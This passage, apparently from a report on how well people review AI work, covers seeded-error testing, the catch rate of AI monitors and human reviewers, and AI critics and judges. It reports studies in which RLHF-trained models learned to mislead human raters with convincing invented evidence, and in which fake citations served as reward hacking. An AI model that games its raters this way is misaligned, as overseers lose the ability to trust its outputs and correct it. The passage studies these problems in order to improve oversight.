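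Practice may do less for reviewers who look at contradictory evidence but don't take it in. In this experiment, eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Training them to open the source would not have helped, because they had already opened it.

### Choosing the feedback when faults are rare

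As in visual search, feedback that mostly confirms sound work can make reviewers less willing to flag errors, but an organization can counter this by choosing which items it gives feedback on. Epping and colleagues tried this in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The task was again to identify cancerous blast cells.

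A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on these and competed on their scores. The other two-thirds were the real work, and blasts made up 20 percent of them for everyone. The researchers set the share of blasts among the feedback images at either 20 or 50 percent. They also had some users answer yes or no and others give the probability that a cell was a blast.

When blasts made up 20 percent of the feedback, individuals missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15 percent of normal cells. These rates were similar for both forms of answer. When blasts made up 50 percent of the feedback, individuals missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. This also happened with both forms of answer. The real work had not changed, so the feedback must have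 caused the shift. The pattern fits a lower criterion, meaning that people needed less evidence to call a cell a blast, so balanced feedback is useful mainly where misses are the worse mistake.

Probabilities also allow a correction afterward. If people's answers are systematically too low, the images with known answers reveal by how much. Epping and colleagues used this formula, in which p is the original probability and f is the corrected one:

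ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Changing β moves all the probabilities up or down, while changing α pushes them toward or away from 50 percent. If α is 1, for instance, a β of about 1.7 turns 36 percent into 75 percent. The researchers corrected each person's answers separately, then averaged nine people's answers for each image and corrected the averages too. An image counted as a blast if the result was above 50 percent.

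| With 20 percent blasts in the feedback | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people's yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people's probabilities, uncorrected | well below 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected | about 9% | about 3% |

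Correcting individuals' ratings greatly increased their misses. Epping and colleagues point out that each person saw only a modest number of images with known answers, so these corrections can be unstable and too large. The 50 percent cutoff may also have contributed. If the cells that someone rates at 60 percent are blasts only 40 percent of the time, an accurate correction lowers those ratings to 40 percent, and the cells then count as normal. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the cutoff should be far below 50 percent anyway.

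Correcting the group's average fixed most of this. Before the correction, every image with an average between 29 and 43 percent counted as normal, though about three-quarters of them were blasts. The correction moved many of these images above the cutoff. The full procedure missed 9 of every 100 blasts, compared with 28 for a vote on yes-or-no answers, and produced slightly more false alarms.

Few organizations can have nine people review each AI-written contract. The feedback also took time, because users labeled one known image for every two real ones. That is manageable when each item takes seconds, but it would add six minutes per draft for someone who spends 12 minutes on each. A lesson from the experiment that takes less work to apply is to keep two sets of known items. Epping and colleagues recommend one set in which faults are as common as in the real work, for measuring accuracy,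 and another in which they are more common, for feedback.

### How to plant errors in the work

Known items are easy to mix into a stream of cell images. In documents or code, an organization usually has to make them by putting seeded errors into work that would otherwise be sound. A careful program has five steps:

1. Collect real faults. The best ones come from complaints, audits and incidents, because reviewers have already missed them. Copy each fault into an output of the same kind that an expert has checked thoroughly.
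2. Mix the altered outputs into the normal queue at random. Keep a list of where they are, and tell reviewers that the program exists but not which items belong to it.
3. After the reviewer decides, show them the fault and whether they caught it.
4. Replace the altered output with the sound original before anyone can use it, whatever the reviewer decided.
5. Calculate the catch rate and its margin of error, separately for each important kind of fault if there are enough of them.

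Suppose a team catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, or 75 percent. If p is the catch rate and n the number of seeded errors, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.75 × 0.25/40) ≈ 0.068

The 95 percent margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 13 percentage points, so the true catch rate probably lies between 62 and 88 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better with small samples, gives 60 to 86 percent.

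The catch rate also lets the team estimate how many real faults it missed, which it couldn't do by counting only the faults it found. If the team found 12 real faults in the same period, and it catches real and seeded faults equally often, there were about 12/0.75 = 16 real faults, of which 4 got through. If the catch rate were 86 percent, about 2 would have got through, and if it were 60 percent, about 8.

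Forty seeded errors are enough to show that a team misses a substantial share of faults, but not to rank its members. If four reviewers each received ten of them, one who caught nine and one who caught six could easily be equally good. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes almost 290 seeded errors.

The team also needs some outputs known to be sound, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. If the team also rejects 8 of 160 sound outputs, its false alarm rate is 5 percent and its sensitivity is about 2.3. No one could achieve that sensitivity just by being suspicious.

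### Airports and laboratories

Other fields have tested people this way for years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often they spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose results only the testers know, alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions.

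The X-ray system is unusually well suited to seeding because the weapon exists only on the screen. Nobody has to take it out of a bag afterward, and the screener can learn from the software at once whether the alarm was a test. Laboratory staff typically know when a sample is a test, so the result shows more about what they can do when they are paying attention than about what they do in routine work.

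Anthropic's test of permission requests worked much like the X-ray system, because the dangerous command existed only on the tester's screen. With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error on their rejection rate was about 2 percentage points.

### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. People tend to invent recognizable faults, such as a wrong date, while an AI's own mistakes can blend into the surrounding text. In the example, if the team catches only half of real faults, then it found 12 and missed another 12, not 4. Seeding copies of real faults reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because no one can copy a fault that nobody has noticed. An organization can check for the bias by having experts audit a sample of approved work. If they find many more errors than the catch rate predicts, the seeded ones were too easy. Until then, the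 catch rate for seeded errors is best read as an upper limit on the rate for real ones.

Reviewers can also learn what the planted errors look like, especially if one person writes them all. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. Suspicion can also help, because a reviewer who knows that any draft might contain a planted error has a reason to read every draft and may find real errors as a result. It does harm if reviewers look for signs that an error was planted instead of looking for errors. An organization could check for this by showing people a mixture of real and planted errors and asking which are which. If people can tell them apart, the organization needs new planted errors.

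Planting errors also makes errors more common. Adding 40 faulty outputs to 1,000 that contain 16 real faults raises the share of faulty work from 1.6 to 5.4 percent, which may make reviewers readier to report a fault. That helps while the seeding continues, but the catch rate measured during that time could fall if the seeding stopped. Matching the true rate exactly takes a lot of reviewing, because when 1 percent of outputs are faulty, reviewers have to check 4,000 to see 40 faults.

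The most serious objection is that a planted error could reach a patient, a court or a live product. In the example, reviewers missed ten of the 40 planted errors. If the organization removes each of those by hand and succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance that at least one gets out is still almost 10 percent. Removal therefore has to be automatic and independent of the reviewer's decision. For instance, the system can put the error in a copy that it cannot send or merge, and keep the original elsewhere. If approval takes effect immediately and no one can undo it, the organization should run the test in a simulation, even though people may behave differently there.

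### What organizations are asked to do

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, want frontier AI companies to disclose results of this kind. Under their November 2026 proposal, a company would plant flaws across its AI agents' activity, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report what share got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. It would also plant flawed proposals among the major decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and report how often people overrode them.

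Pistillo and colleagues worry that people now see very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues say that no one has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Apollo could gain work if such tests became standard, but that doesn't weaken the case for finding out how accurate the reviewers are.

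A single figure for flaws that pass both layers could hide the decline in human review that the proposal is meant to reveal. Suppose the monitors catch 90 percent of planted flaws and people catch 30 percent of the rest, so 7 percent get through. If the monitors improve to 97 percent and people stop catching anything, only 3 percent get through, and the company's figure improves. Companies would have to report the human catch rate separately to show the decline.

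The company would also have to report how often managers rejected sound proposals. Override rates alone are a poor measure of judgment, because managers could score perfectly by rejecting every proposal.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it and to disregard or reverse the output. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

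Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A provider might try to meet its awareness requirement with a notice or a short lesson, but a warning may not be enough. Students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had been warned that their aid could fail, yet four in five of those without practice overlooked the first fault the aid missed. The delay gives providers and the organizations that use their systems time to run seeded tests and find out whether their overseers do better than those students.

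## What changes when the reviewer cannot judge the work unaided?

Lijo's search model is based on the assumption that looking longer finds more faults, which fails when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognize them. A manager who can't read code may look at a faulty function for an hour without noticing the fault, so such a reviewer finding nothing is weak evidence that the work is sound. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are faulty. If a reviewer who would recognize 95 percent of faults reads a draft thoroughly and finds nothing, the chance that it is faulty falls to about 0.6 percent. If the reviewer would recognize only 25 percent of faults, the chance falls only to 7.7 percent.

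The model also assumes that the AI's faults don't depend on what reviewers overlook, but training can break this assumption. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI learns to produce outputs that score well. Only errors that raters notice lower the score. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and raters notice 15 of them. If training makes the errors in ten of those 15 too subtle for raters to notice, instead of removing them, raters catch only five of the 20 wrong outputs.

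### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories, arguing for each answer, and to write short programs. The training rewarded outputs that an automatic stand-in for human raters approved. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often these reviewers approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

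| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were correct barely more often. Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests. The trained models' arguments contradicted themselves less and contained more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from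 before the training usually failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, they became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The training program had cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check whether the answer was right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50.

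They didn't repeat the part with human reviewers or rerun the programming experiment, in which the training program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that training for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But the increases in the table are poor estimates of what a well-run training process would do, and better evidence of what happens when the grader can't check the work. Much like a reviewer without the relevant knowledge, a grader without the story can only reward what sounds right.

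Later work suggests that errors don't always become harder to see. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to persuade and found that their invented claims became more obvious as training went on, at least to the AI that checked them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines a case closer to everyday review. Raters seldom take the time to open sources, so an answer that only looks sourced usually earns the same approval as one that is. The paper reports a mild form of this problem in released models that nobody had deliberately trained to misbehave.

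### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

A reviewer who can't find the faults can ask another AI to look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. The AI critic caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did, but it also invented problems and raised trivial ones more often.

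Some contractors started from the AI's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and invented fewer. So the people helped mainly by removing false alarms, which requires knowing enough to recognize them.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique found this in 6 percent of cases. But the first figure includes only answers the critic had flagged, so the critic may have helped people see faults, or it may only have picked out answers that were more likely to have them. Some contractors may also have believed the critic about a fault that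 wasn't there.

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Google DeepMind asked people to check sentences written by Gemini, with and without help from an AI fact-checker that searched the web. The study focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. Without help, people were right about 71 percent of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was right and 62 percent when it was wrong. When people saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations, they were right 79 percent of the time when its verdict was right and 64 percent when it was wrong, and the second increase was small enough to be chance. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided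 people when it was wrong.

In a later round, the same pool of raters had become better at fact-checking, and the search results and quotations no longer helped them. A display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

Those raters could judge most sentences without help. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions they could rarely answer, including graduate-level science. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people alone were right 28.4 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with an explanation for each, raised this to 38.3 percent, but the AI alone was right 37.7 percent of the time. Most of the gain came from cases where the AI's suggestions were right, with no significant gain where they were wrong. So AI help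 brought people up to the AI's level but did little to help them catch its mistakes. Across all tasks, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, which limits how much human corrections can improve the results.

Help works better when it replaces a hard search with an easy check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. They checked each case, which had about 55 pages of documents, against seven legal requirements. Half of the students saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the pages they came from. These students were right on about 94 percent of requirements, compared with 88 percent for the others, and took 26 percent less time.

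The students also seem to have become better at telling good cases from bad. For defects serious enough to make a case fail, the share of faulty cases rejected rose from 73 to 82 percent, while the share of sound cases wrongly rejected fell from 18 to 9 percent. Sensitivity therefore rose from about 1.5 to 2.3, but there were only 11 such faulty cases, so the higher rejection rate reflects just one more correct rejection. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The clearest gains were on requirements that meant searching many pages for a date, an address or a balance. Checking a date takes no special skill once a student has the right page.

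AI help can also add to reviewers' work. When Meta showed code reviewers AI-written fixes based on their comments, reviews took longer because the reviewers felt they had to check the fixes too, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Showing reviewers the fixes only when they asked removed the delay. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5 percent of people's.

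### How much do AI checkers catch?

A reviewer who can't judge the work unaided depends on the accuracy of the person or tool that checks it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Depending on the model and how much effort the researchers told it to use, they accepted 45 to 78 percent of the wrong changes and rejected 6 to 20 percent of the correct ones.

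The best setting, the Opus model at high effort, had a sensitivity of about 1.7, well below Ana's 2.85. If one change in six is wrong, accepting only the changes it approves raises the share that are correct from 83.3 to 91.2 percent. That is useful, but almost one accepted change in 11 is still wrong. Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium.

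These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues include people who build an AI review tool, though the results don't make such tools look good.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

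Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and pooling the systems' comments could produce many. The 11 systems on Litvak's list made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and others may describe real problems in the original papers, but a reviewer who can't judge the comments can't separate these from the false alarms. The systems date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may catch more errors.

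AI checkers are particularly weak at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes identical except for one error, and measured how often a judge gave the faulty note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Across eight designs, the judges were right 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent when it was a missing fact.

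In practice, a judge sees one note and has no perfect copy to compare it with. When tested this way, the best of the eight designs, which combined eight scores for each note, flagged 8.3 percent of notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions didn't make it usable either.

Giving the judge something definite to look for helped. One method first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. It flagged 24.6 percent of notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of complete ones. A single prompt telling the judge to follow the same steps flagged 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of complete ones. Both still missed most omissions. People may not share this particular weakness. Fox and colleagues note that physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies caught omissions about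 as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI had found problems in computer code that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened. One scientist confirmed an AI reviewer's claims by asking Claude Code, another AI. A second opinion like this is worth less if the two systems make the same mistakes.

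Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 errors. The number both miss is 20 times the chance that the second misses an error the first missed.

| Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Errors that both miss, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 4 |
| 60% | 12 |
| 100% (identical misses) | 20 |

The second checker is equally accurate in both rows, but it catches 16 of the first one's misses in the top row and none in the bottom row. So two checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors will together miss 4 percent only if their misses are independent.

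Litvak's results show that real systems are far from independent. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently at their measured rates, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500. Instead, all of them missed seven in 100. Some of the 11 were the same model with different settings, but the main reason is probably that some omissions are hard for every current system to detect. Pooling different systems still raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 in 100, but running the general models three times found no additional errors. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, every verdict was the same.

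Using more accurate models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models, and also found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. A checker from another company may therefore help, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The studies measured different tasks, so a reviewer can't assume that switching companies is enough. Switching to a different kind of judge may not be enough either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and language models tended to be wrong in the same places.

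A majority vote among models can reject the right answer even when some of them gave it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Giving weaker models an equal vote may explain part of that gap. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but a person who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one unless it cites something they can check, such as the text of a statute.

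Reviewers can find some shared errors without knowing the answer by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. If the models all say that a contract is valid and, when asked differently, that it is void, at least one answer must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method misses consistent errors, because models that share a false belief and apply it everywhere will never contradict themselves or each other.

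### What a person can still check

Reviewers who can't judge a whole piece of work can often judge parts of it. The law students did this when they compared a date with the page it came from. A reader can also open a report's sources and check whether the quoted words are there and what surrounds them. The context matters because some of the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment used selective quotations from real passages to support a wrong answer. If the reader lacks the expertise to understand the source, they can confirm the quotation but not the conclusion.

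Tests let people judge results without understanding how they were produced. A payroll manager who can't read code can still work out by hand what three employees should be paid, including one who left in the middle of the month, and compare the program's answers. But wrong programs can easily pass if the tests are few and simple, as they were in Wen and colleagues' pilot study, where students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. The manager should use the payroll rules to choose cases, including unusual ones, before seeing the program or its tests.

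Scope is often easier to check than correctness. Before reading the work, the reviewer can list what the request requires and look for each item, much as the better AI judges did with facts from the transcript. A patient's relative may not know whether a care plan gives the right dose, but can notice that it doesn't mention an allergy. A manager can see that an AI asked to fix a date format has also changed the access rules. The list only includes what the reviewer knows to ask for, so an expert should write it for work that comes up repeatedly.

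For everything else, the reviewer has to rely on past audits by people who can judge the work. Experts with plenty of time can often determine whether a sample of outputs is correct, even if nobody can do so for every output. Wen and colleagues could measure their reviewers' mistakes because three to five people without a time limit had determined the answer to each story question, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. By the rule for clean audits, 59 sound outputs in a row are enough to show that fewer than 5 percent are faulty, but auditors have to start a new record for each new version of the AI. A long record of approvals by ordinary reviewers can't replace these audits, because approvals can rise without the work becoming more correct.
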